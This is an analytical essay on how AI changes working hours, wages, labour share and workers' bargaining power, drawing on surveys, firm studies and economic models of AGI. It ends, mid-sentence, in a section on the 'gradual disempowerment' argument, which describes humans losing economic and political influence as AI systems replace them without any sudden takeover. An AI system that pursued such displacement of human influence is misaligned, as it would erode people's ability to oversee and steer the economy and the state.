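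AI saves most workers less than an hour a week, and a small group gets most of the saved time. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). Only a third said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, while the 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% saved at least an hour, compared with 20% of those who had only finished high school. The respondents came from online panels rather than a random sample, so the survey may overstate how many people use AI heavily. In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found a similar spread among workers who had used AI in the past week. Of these, 3% had needed extra time, 10% had saved nothing, a quarter had saved less than an hour,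 and 15% had saved more than four hours.

AI may save workers more time as it takes over whole tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, found that people reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI helped with part of the work and 53% of the tasks where it did most or all of the work. All these figures rely on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI.

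### Slack or other tasks

Some workers seem to keep part of the saved time for themselves while at work. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025, of whom 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week. These users reported how AI had changed the time they spent on each of their main tasks and how much they now produced, with their output before AI set at 100. Their working time, excluding breaks and idle time, fell by 3.8%, which amounts to 1.4% across all workers. About half of the users saved almost no time, and a typical user's savings came mostly from a single task.

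The correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008, which is practically zero. It should have been higher if workers had used the time to do more of the same work. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure, doing the same work with less time and effort. This makes sense for a salaried employee with a fixed workload, who earns nothing extra by producing more and can slow down without losing pay, unlike someone who moves to part-time work. Workers who saved more time also reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even after Suh and Oh allowed for changes in output.

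The figures do not fully support that conclusion. A correlation of zero does not show whether average output rose or fell, and 36% of users said theirs had fallen, often because they were not yet used to the tools. On-the-job leisure also rose by only 1.3 percentage points of the time people spent at work. If they had stayed at work as long as before and had been busy for most of that time, a 3.8% cut in active work would have raised on-the-job leisure by at least three points. Over half of the saved time must have gone elsewhere, unless people's answers were inconsistent.

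Danish workers gave a very different account when asked directly. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in late 2024 in eleven occupations that chatbots can help with, including accounting, teaching and software development. Among chatbot users, 85% said they used the saved time for other job tasks. About 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Employees may be reluctant to tell a government statistics office that they are taking more breaks. But the Korean survey could also count other work as leisure. For example, someone who spends an hour less on reports and an hour more with clients has saved time without writing more reports.

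Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of Danish users had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with 8% elsewhere. Over a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or making sure that AI use followed the rules, and another quarter was fitting the tools into existing routines. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly monitoring their students' use of AI.

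Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the survey to official monthly records of pay and hours. They compared users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By December 2024, using chatbots had changed neither hours nor earnings by more than 2% on average. Daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour a day had no detectable gain in earnings.

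This is weaker evidence against shorter hours than it appears. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models* (2025), put the average time saving at 3%. If users had taken a fifth of that as free time, their hours would have fallen by 0.6%, too little for the comparison to detect. The records do rule out that users took all the saved time as shorter recorded hours, but they cannot show whether people worked less hard during those hours, and they may miss unpaid work in the evening. The study also found no gain in earnings, and workers without a raise had no extra income to exchange for free time.

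Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) quotes the results of a randomised trial in which half of 6,000 office workers received an AI tool built into their existing email, document and meeting software. Over six months, those who used the tool spent three hours less a week on email, a reduction of 25%, and seemed to finish documents somewhat faster. Averaged over everyone offered the tool, including people who ignored it, the saving on email was 1.4 hours a week. Time in meetings did not change significantly. An employee can answer email faster on her own, but she needs other people's agreement to shorten a meeting or her working day.

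### Longer hours in AI-exposed occupations

AI could also lengthen the working day. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined the time diaries of 124,385 Americans from 2004 to 2023, excluding the technology sector. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how closely the technology relates to their tasks, and compared an occupation at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, the increase in weekly work was 3.75 hours larger in the more exposed occupation, and the fall in weekly leisure was 3.85 hours larger. Over the whole period, people in the more exposed occupation worked 2.25 hours more a week, or 1.15 hours more after adjusting for lasting differences between occupations. People mostly gave up time for relaxing, socialising and travel, while their screen time hardly changed.

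Jiang and colleagues explain the longer hours through three channels, using a standard model of pay and effort. An employer cannot observe effort e directly, only output X = k·e plus random noise, where k is the worker's productivity. Pay is α + βX, a fixed sum plus a share β of output. If effort costs the worker ce²/2, she chooses e = βk/c. A larger share makes her work harder but also exposes her pay to more luck, for which the employer has to compensate her. In the simplest version of the model, the best share is

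β = k²/(k² + r·c·σ²)

where r measures how much she dislikes risk and σ² how noisy the measure of output is.

The first channel is productivity. If k, c, r and σ² all equal 1, the worker receives half of her output and chooses an effort of 0.5. An AI tool that raises k by 10% increases her effort by about 20%, because each hour produces more and the employer offers her a larger share. The second channel is monitoring. If AI surveillance halves the noise, her share of output, β, rises from a half to two thirds, and she works a third harder. The third is bargaining power, which determines how much of the gain she keeps overall. The simplest version of the model leaves out the income effect, so a larger fixed sum α would not change her effort, but Jiang and colleagues include it. Workers who keep much of the gain can then take more free time, which offsets the first two channels, while workers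 who keep little have no such reason to cut their hours.

The evidence for monitoring is the most convincing, because it includes a comparison with self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them. After the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours in occupations that people can do remotely rose by about 2.2 a week more where exposure to AI surveillance was high than where it was low. Self-employed people showed no such effect. On productivity, both hours and wages were higher in occupations where AI mostly assists people than in those where it mostly replaces them. Workers' bargaining power also seemed to limit the increase in hours linked to AI, which was almost three hours a week smaller where employers struggled to keep staff.

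However, the ChatGPT result is too large to be a credible effect of ChatGPT. If half of the people in the more exposed occupation had used it at work in 2023, and nobody in the less exposed one had, each user would have had to work 7.5 more hours a week to raise the average by 3.75 hours. Actual use was probably lower, since only about a quarter of employed Americans had used generative AI at work by late 2024. The Danish records, which identify the people who used chatbots, show no such increase. Something else probably lengthened the working week in those occupations in 2023.

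Exposure measures make such mistakes easy because they describe what AI might do in an occupation, not who uses it. For the long-run results, Jiang and colleagues had a language model score how closely each occupation's official task list matched about 9,000 influential AI patents. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that exposure scores explain only part of the difference in actual use between occupations, and that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) estimated effects on employment, labour force participation and wages with ten versions of an exposure measure, and the results varied by version. Exposed occupations may also have been on a different path already, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) suggests. If so, researchers who compare the years before and after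 ChatGPT's release could mistake an older trend for an effect of AI.

Software companies have published even more striking figures. *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* comes from ActivTrak, which sells tools for monitoring employees. It compares two groups that may have differed before either used AI. In Denmark, chatbot users earned 4 to 9% more than similar non-users, but that gap existed before chatbots arrived. The longer workdays may likewise predate AI use if busy people have more reason to adopt it.

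### More output and a faster pace

Two studies of individual firms show in more detail how work can expand. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied an American technology company with 200 employees for eight months in 2025. Ye regularly observed people at work, and the researchers conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley, that work had intensified in three ways. Employees took on tasks that used to belong to someone else or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts to AI systems at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several jobs going at once, with AI working on one while they worked on another.

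They did this without being ordered to. They enjoyed the momentum, but looking back over a longer period, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye describes a cycle in which extra effort becomes the standard, and people then work harder to meet it. The study shows how this can happen, but not how often. It covers one company in an unusually enthusiastic industry, has no comparison group, and relies on observation and interviews instead of records of hours.

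*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out to turn saved time into output. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked developers to double the number of pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for approval) they completed each month. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

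Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, so most of it came from developers doing more per working day. The additional pull requests were larger, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Some of the time developers saved on writing code became extra work for reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The company let automated tools do much of the checking, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Twice as many pull requests does not necessarily mean twice as much useful output, particularly when management has made the number a target. Still, this company had unlimited access to AI and a clear goal, and it used the gain to build more software instead of shortening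 the working week.

### Fewer staff

Employers could also use the saved hours to employ fewer people. Surveys of time savings would miss this because they include only people who still have jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment fell sharply after 2022 among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar pattern in Denmark, but they also had data on which workplaces had adopted chatbots. Employment of young workers had fallen no faster in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in others, and hiring and departures had not changed.

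This makes it unlikely that, by the end of 2024, many Danes had lost their jobs because AI saved time at work. It does not show what happened afterwards, when AI became able to do much larger tasks. Employers might also have hired fewer people because they expected AI to improve, and the Danish comparison could miss this if it happened whether or not they had adopted AI. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between AI exposure and employment in American data up to 2023, so longer hours in exposed occupations do not seem to come from people covering for colleagues who had lost their jobs.

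### Time saved at home

At home, no employer can claim the saved time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) analysed web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The researchers classified websites as either leisure or productive, with productive uses including education, job search and looking up information. Households that adopted ChatGPT mostly used it alongside productive browsing. Their total productive time, including time with ChatGPT, did not change, but their leisure browsing increased substantially. The researchers infer that ChatGPT made productive tasks more efficient and that households spent some of the freed time on leisure.

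People may start using ChatGPT because their lives have changed, for example if they have lost a job and have more free time. To avoid mistaking the effects of such changes for the effects of ChatGPT, Blank and colleagues looked at what households had browsed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on the kinds of sites a chatbot can replace were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. The researchers then compared how browsing changed in households with different predicted rates of adoption.

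By this method, adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing by about 30 percentage points and multiplied leisure browsing by about four and a half. These estimates are probably too high. A household one standard deviation higher in predicted usefulness was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. The method essentially divides the difference in leisure browsing between such households by 0.025, which multiplies it by 40. A difference of about 4% is therefore enough to produce the four-and-a-half-fold increase, and any difference in browsing trends unrelated to ChatGPT would also be multiplied by 40.

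The data also leave out phone use and everything people do offline. A household that spends more time on entertainment sites may be watching less television or sleeping less, so its total leisure may not have risen. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a person who finishes a household task early can stop. It also fits the longer hours that Jiang and colleagues report, because the same person could save time on household tasks and work longer for an employer.

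### Who keeps the saved hour

At work, what happens to a saved hour depends on how the worker earns her money and who knows that she has saved it.

| Pay scheme | If only the worker knows | If the employer or client also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Salary with a fixed workload | She can slow down or choose other tasks | The workload may grow |
| Hourly wage | Finishing early would cost her pay, so she has little reason to do it | She may get more tasks or fewer paid hours |
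| Fixed price per job | She earns more per hour and can work less | The price may fall |

Whether a freelancer benefits from the time AI saves her can depend on whether her client knows about it. Suppose she charges $50 for a job that takes five hours, and AI cuts the time to three. If the client doesn't know, she can earn the same $50 and gain two free hours, or take more jobs at almost $17 an hour. If the client finds out and keeps paying the original $10 an hour, the price drops to $30. The client then gets the whole gain, because the freelancer still has to work five hours to earn $50.

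*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports something like this from interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most of them used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Clients who use the same tools learn how quickly the work can be done and start to base what they pay on that. The sample is small, and the interviews do not measure how far prices fell, but competition between freelancers would also push prices down.

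Salaried employees can hide for longer that AI saves them time, because an employer who sees a finished report does not necessarily know how long it took. This may be why Suh and Oh found some slack in Korea. Monitoring makes slack harder to hide, which fits the longer hours Jiang and colleagues found in jobs exposed to surveillance. Even without monitoring, employees who hope for promotion may spend the saved time on more work, as seems to have happened at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied. Their colleagues may then have to do the same to keep up.

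Employers also learn what AI can do as more of their staff use it. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of workers who said that almost everyone at their workplace used AI reported that their employer now expected more work from them, compared with 25% of those who said that only a few people used it. This does not prove that wider use raises expectations, because demanding employers may adopt AI sooner, but it suggests that on-the-job leisure is easiest to keep while AI is still uncommon in a workplace. Suh and Oh expect that employers will need performance incentives and redesigned jobs to turn the saved time into output. Employers who introduce them would take back free time that some of their workers already have.

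## Pay, income and hours if AI can do nearly all work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing resources. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects AGI to raise productivity to unprecedented levels while diminishing the role of labour. In that case, past working hours may be a poor guide to future ones. For two centuries, growth reached most people as higher wages, which both discourage and encourage work. Under AGI, growth might reach them as dividends or transfers, which only discourage work, or it might not reach them at all.

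In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar points to the European aristocrats of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century literature, who lived on rent from their land and left work to the lower classes. An hour of work would have added little to their income. Today, highly paid people work longer hours than others, probably because so much of their income comes from wages.

### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

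The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what competitive markets would pay people once AGI exists and compute keeps growing. In this model, either people or computers can do each kind of work. If people supply L hours of it and computers spend Q units of compute on it, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where α (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. Before AGI, α is infinite for many kinds of work, because no amount of compute can do them. AGI makes it finite for all of them, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. It may still be very high. Restrepo thinks AI could match even the best therapist, but perhaps at an impractical cost.

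Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount or value of this work also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include energy, food, shelter and science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising excessively. Arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work may be supplementary, and Restrepo suspects that academic economics is too.

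Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. For example, if firms left all deliveries to people, computers would make more and more goods that nobody had time to deliver, so firms would profit from using some of the compute for deliveries. People may still do bottleneck work alongside computers, and firms may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

Automating the bottlenecks changes how compute affects wages. Suppose that before AGI, output is √(Q × L). People and computers need each other, and quadrupling the amount of compute doubles both output and the hourly wage. After AGI, computers can do the people's part as well. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

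Y = A(Q + αL)

where A is the value of the goods that one unit of compute produces. Compute and labour now add up instead of multiplying. An extra hour of work is worth Aα, the same as the compute that could replace it, and more compute no longer raises the wage. If someone can do several kinds of work, she earns most in the one that takes the most compute to replace.

For example, if replacing an hour of work takes 10 units of compute and each unit produces $3 of goods, the wage is $30 an hour. A hundred workers then produce as much in an hour as 1,000 units of compute. Workers receive half of all income if the economy's computers supply another 1,000 units, and 1% if they supply 99,000, although each worker earns $30 an hour in both cases. As compute grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than the cost of the compute needed to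 replace them, since firms would otherwise automate it.

Wages don't fall to zero in this model as compute becomes abundant, because computers also make the goods that wages buy. Each unit of compute still produces $3 of goods, however many units there are. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, and output per unit of compute keeps rising. Restrepo's equations then imply that wages rise too, but more slowly than output. The size of the gains depends partly on β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 3 and compute grows by 9% a year, wages grow by 3% a year and output by 12%.

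The model does not include a timeline. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would perform nearly 10²⁶, about 80,000 times as many as the computers. The comparison is crude, because a computer does not have to imitate a brain to do a job.

### Whether total wages could fall

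Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before automation. If 1% of workers, with the usual mix of skills, left the AI economy and went back to producing things the old way, they would produce 1% of the old output, and the AI economy would lose output equal to their wages. If those wages were less than what they could produce the old way, their leaving would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must have been earning at least as much as before automation.

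This result concerns total wages, so some workers can still lose. It also starts from an economy with no automation. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that workers might not gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. If an hour of work would have earned $10 in a world without computers and earns $30 now, the wage could fall to $15 without contradicting the theorem.

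Restrepo describes how that could happen during the transition. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, wages can rise or fall suddenly. People with skills AI still lacks may earn a large premium, but when AI can do every task in their occupation, their pay immediately drops to the cost of the compute that can replace them.

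The proof also assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. If production needs land or energy as well, workers who left the AI economy would have to outbid the owners of data centres for them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard production function to show what follows. Suppose output is proportional to

L^0.6 × K^0.3 × T^0.1

where L is the combined work of people and AI, K is capital such as factories and roads, and T is land. If L and K both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, output rises about 500-fold, but the wage falls by half. Land rents rise 500-fold. Leaving aside income from capital, someone with only a wage is half as rich as before, while someone who also owns an average share of the land is about seventy times as rich. Restrepo notes that wages and land rents together would still rise,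 which is true here but would not help a tenant.

Barnett expects that better technology may offset the fall in wages for many years. But physics limits technological progress, and he guesses that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Restrepo considers the danger limited, partly because AGI would help people find more energy and usable land. Many economists reply to such fears with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that people gain by specialising and trading even with partners who are better at everything. Barnett points out that this principle ensures that people can find some work, but not that the work pays enough to buy food.

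The money people save on other things can also end up raising the price of scarce land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that automation raises the price of scarce goods when people spend less in total on the automated ones. If households that spent $60 of every $100 on automated goods now need only $20, they have $80 instead of $40 to spend on a fixed number of homes, and home prices double.

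Thompson and colleagues also object to Restrepo's assumption that when all kinds of work double, people's benefit from them doubles too. This rules out positional goods and the possibility that people get enough of some goods. Another objection is that the model assumes that compute will keep growing. Improvements in processor performance per dollar slowed from 48% a year in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, but better algorithms have made up for much of this. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Slower growth in compute might therefore mainly delay Restrepo's economy, while scarce land and energy could reverse the model's result for wages.

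Restrepo has disclosed that he has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Anthropic develops the AI system Claude. Readers can check the proofs, but the assumptions are a matter of judgement.

### Three scenarios for 2030

AI could change pay and employment a great deal long before it can do everything. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy up to 2030. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) identifies Korinek as Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies.

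In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers and include management, professional, sales and office jobs. It makes some of these workers more productive and replaces others, who then have to look for new jobs. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, how widely firms use it and how easily displaced workers find new jobs. Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is.

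| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
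| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario.

Even in the extreme scenario, total labour income is about the same as it would be without AI, because workers receive a smaller share of a much larger economy. Almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue that a collapse in the labour share need not make workers poorer. If output per person would have grown by 2% a year without AI, and the labour share fell from 60% to 40% over ten years, growth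 of about 6.2% a year would keep labour income per person on its old path.

The results depend heavily on how easily firms can add capital such as data centres. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 30% higher than without AI if firms can get any amount of capital at the usual return, but 9% lower if capital is hard to expand. Benjamin Jones argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that bottlenecks and falling prices could make automation good for workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive even when automation is nearly complete, if people become productive enough at the remaining tasks or capital grows fast enough.

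Korinek and colleagues take the supply of labour as given, so none of the three scenarios shows how much leisure people would choose. In the model, nobody works less because they have become richer, and everyone without a job is looking for one. If hours responded to wages at the historical elasticity of −0.2, the higher average wage in the extreme scenario would shorten a 40-hour week by about 45 minutes. The additional unemployment in that scenario removes over four times as much work, or almost three and a half hours a week when averaged across everyone who would otherwise have had a job.

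The model also leaves out advances in robotics and any fall in consumer spending after people lose their jobs. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Charles Jones expects the largest gains to take longer, because growth cannot speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026).

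### Working hours with and without unearned income

The household model used earlier to explain the long decline in working hours can also show how the form of income matters under AGI. I again set σ = 1.75 and θ = 0.5. The table shows what the woman who works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour and has no other income would choose in four possible futures, all at today's prices.

| Her situation | Hours a week | Weekly income |
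|---|---|---|
| Her wage rises to $200 an hour | 25 | $5,050 |
| Her wage stays at $20, and she receives $7,200 a week in dividends or transfers | 6 | $7,300 |
| Her wage stays at $20, and she receives nothing else | 40 | $800 |
| Her wage falls to $10, and she receives nothing else | 46 | $460 |

In the first two cases, she would have $8,000 a week, ten times her original income, if she kept working 40 hours. At a wage of $200 an hour, each hour off costs her $200, so she gives up only 15 hours of work. With the dividends, an hour off still costs her only $20, which she hardly needs, so she gives up 34 hours.

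The women in the second and third cases could live in the same economy. If wages made up 10% of income before anyone cut their hours, and all households owned equal shares of the rest, each would receive nine times its earnings as unearned income (ignoring what the economy must invest). If a few households owned everything, the others would still work 40 hours, however productive AI had become. Who gets the leisure would therefore depend on who owns the compute and how much of the proceeds governments transfer to everyone else. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns.

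Unearned income also makes Keynes's fifteen-hour week much easier to reach. On wages alone, she would need a 135-fold raise to choose it. If her wage stayed at $20 an hour, she would choose it once she received about $2,150 a week in unearned income, or 2.7 times her original earnings. Her living standard would roughly triple.

The exact figures are unreliable because they change greatly with σ and θ. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which models how AI affects jobs, sets σ at 0.6 and uses 1 as a check. The table shows the first two cases with these and other values.

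| Values used | Hours at ten times the wage | Hours with nine times her earnings as unearned income |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.75, θ = 0.5 | 25 | 6 |
| σ = 1.5, θ = 1 | 25 | 1.5 |
| σ = 4, θ = 1/11 | 25 | 18 |
| σ = 1, θ = 0.5 | 40 | 13 |
| σ = 0.6, θ = 0.5 | 57 | 20 |

The first three rows fit the past response to wages equally well, but her hours with dividends range from 1.5 to 18 across them. In the last row, higher wages lengthen the working week, which contradicts the long-run record. In every row she works much less with dividends than with an equivalent raise, so that comparison is more reliable than any single figure. Lottery winners also worked less, but few received close to nine times their earnings every year for life.

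The example also assumes that she can work exactly six hours, although few employers offer such a job. Many people in her position would probably quit altogether. It also keeps her wage fixed even if everyone receives the same dividend. That would be unrealistic today, but in Restrepo's economy employers could replace the missing hours with compute instead of raising pay. Restrepo's title refers to the idea that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but nobody would miss them in a world with AGI.

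### Chosen leisure and lost work

A fall in employment could mean that people have become rich enough to stop working or that they have lost their livelihoods. The *Wall Street Journal* recently asked a panel of economists what AI would do to the number of jobs. Five expected a net loss, eight no change and two a net gain. Chandar was one of the five, but expects people to leave work over several decades mainly because they no longer need the money. If the government gave everyone a million dollars a year, Chandar argues, fewer people would work and most would be much better off. If it gave the million only to those who worked 40 hours a week, many would work 40 hours. The same wealth could thus produce very different amounts of leisure, depending on the conditions attached to it.

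Unemployment figures do not always separate chosen leisure from lost work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 18% because their wages fall slowly. If wages instead adjust at once, it is below 3%, but these workers' pay is 42% lower than it would be without AI. In reality, some people would refuse to work for so little. A designer who gives up looking for work and lives on her husband's pay is no longer officially unemployed, even though she has lost most of what her work was worth.

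A better test is whether people could still afford their former standard of living without the job. Someone who turns down work because her dividends cover her expenses has gained leisure. If she turns it down because the pay no longer covers child care and commuting, she has gained time but lost income. To distinguish these cases, surveys would have to record unearned income and consumption as well as hours.

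If workers were compensated, some of the work they lost could become leisure. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income at its level without AI and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. A less powerful AI could be harder to compensate for. In one variant, GDP is only 7.2% higher, but AI replaces many workers and capital is hard to expand, so keeping cognitive workers' income at that level would take 84% of the gain.

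### Work that people might keep

The household model treats every hour of work as a burden, but some people like their jobs. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), a literature review published by Brookings, concludes that the relationship between work and meaning varies greatly and is much less clear than people usually think. If the woman with the dividends enjoyed her first ten hours of work each week, she would work at least ten hours instead of six.

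Customers may also prefer a human even when a machine does the job better. In slides on AI's economic effects, Charles Jones notes that chess is more popular than ever although a phone can beat the world's best player, and suggests that people may also value art, music and sport because other people produce them. AEI's *The End of Work* gives personal trainers and carers for the elderly as further examples. Restrepo doubts that such preferences would always survive. An AI therapist with perfect knowledge of its patient, available at any hour, might win over people who now insist on a human, and few parents would refuse their child a better diagnosis because it came from a machine.

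Thompson and colleagues reply that in sport the human struggle is part of what spectators pay for, so no amount of compute can replace an athlete. If they are right, Restrepo's cap on wages doesn't apply to such work. Suppose people always spend a tenth of their income on services that only humans can provide. If income rises a hundredfold and people supply the same hours of these services, hourly pay for that work also rises a hundredfold, and the labour share cannot fall below 10%. Whether this happens depends on how much people want human services once machines offer good, much cheaper alternatives, and nobody can observe that yet.

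Even then, pleasant work might not provide a living for people who own no assets. Someone with large dividends who loves playing music might perform for very little, which would push down the pay of musicians who depend on their fees. Less enjoyable work, such as caring for someone at night, would attract fewer volunteers, so customers who wanted a human to do it would have to pay more.

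## Whether people keep their bargaining power and influence when they work less

People who live well on dividends or transfers could still lose influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. In the past, employers and rulers often made concessions to workers because they depended on their labor. Several writers on AI fear that people will lose this bargaining power once machines can do their work, a concern about people becoming unnecessary rather than working fewer hours.

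### Short hours, replaceability and lack of income

An engineer who works fifteen hours a week may have more bargaining power than a clerk who works forty. Suppose the engineer belongs to a small team that keeps an electricity grid running, and nobody else knows how to do it. If the team goes on strike, a city may lose power. The clerk processes insurance claims, which an AI system could do about as well, so the insurer would buy that system if the clerk went on strike. A retired nurse with a state pension has no work to withhold, but she can still vote against politicians who want to cut her pension.

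A simple bargaining model shows what matters. Let r be the most an employer would pay for a week's work rather than go without the worker, and b the least she would accept rather than leave. If they split the difference, her weekly pay is

w = (r + b)/2

Suppose a power grid would lose $10,000 a week without its engineer, who works fifteen hours and would accept $600. If her wage is set halfway between those figures, she earns $5,300. A clerk works forty hours and would accept $400, but an AI system could do his work for $500, so by the same rule he earns $450. If the price of the system falls to $300, which is less than he would accept, he loses his job, and a shorter week would not have made him harder to replace.

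Income affects the worker's side of the bargain. Someone with savings or dividends needs her job less, so her b is higher. Unions keep strike funds for the same reason. If dividends raised the engineer's b to $2,000, her pay would rise to $6,000. The clerk could gain at most $50 this way, because the insurer will never pay him more than $500. Unearned income therefore strengthens the bargaining position of workers whom employers still need, but it doesn't increase employers' need for them.

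The model covers one worker at a time, but strikers act together. If the grid operator trains more engineers so that all of them can work short weeks, they can cover for one another and no single engineer is essential, but together they can still turn off the power. Similarly, the railways could have replaced any one of the American workers who won an eight-hour law in 1916, but not all of them at once.

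Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that generative AI is already weakening workers' bargaining power. They cite a study of online freelance work in which the number of writing and coding jobs on offer fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers with fewer jobs to choose from are less able to refuse low pay. But clients can drop a freelancer more easily than an employer can replace a whole department, so such an effect would probably appear first in freelance work.

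### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without any sudden takeover. Its economic argument starts from the premise that economies serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make food, homes and films because people buy them. Workers can strike and customers can boycott, so firms have to take some account of what both want.

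The next premise is that AI removes this dependence. If AI systems work better and more cheaply than people, a firm that keeps its staff will lose business to one that replaces them with AI. Managers and investors face the same pressure, because AI may also come to make better decisions than they do. Competition could have this effect even if nobody intends it and no AI system rebels.

This premise requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving before it could do some essential work, the people who did that work would be in the engineer's position, and everyone else's influence would depend partly on whether those people supported them.

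Kulveit and colleagues conclude that human influence would fall even if people stayed rich. Suppose people start with all the income in an economy, and their income grows by 3% a year while the whole economy, run mostly by AI, grows by 10%. After fifty years they are more than four times as rich, but the economy is 117 times as large, so they receive less than 4% of its income. This loss of share is relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer get what they need, for example because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment might be pleasant to live through, but people with 4% of the income would have trouble stopping the rest of the economy from bidding up the price of land.

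Restrepo's falling labour share describes a similar decline, but a share of income is an incomplete measure of power. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines human economic power as

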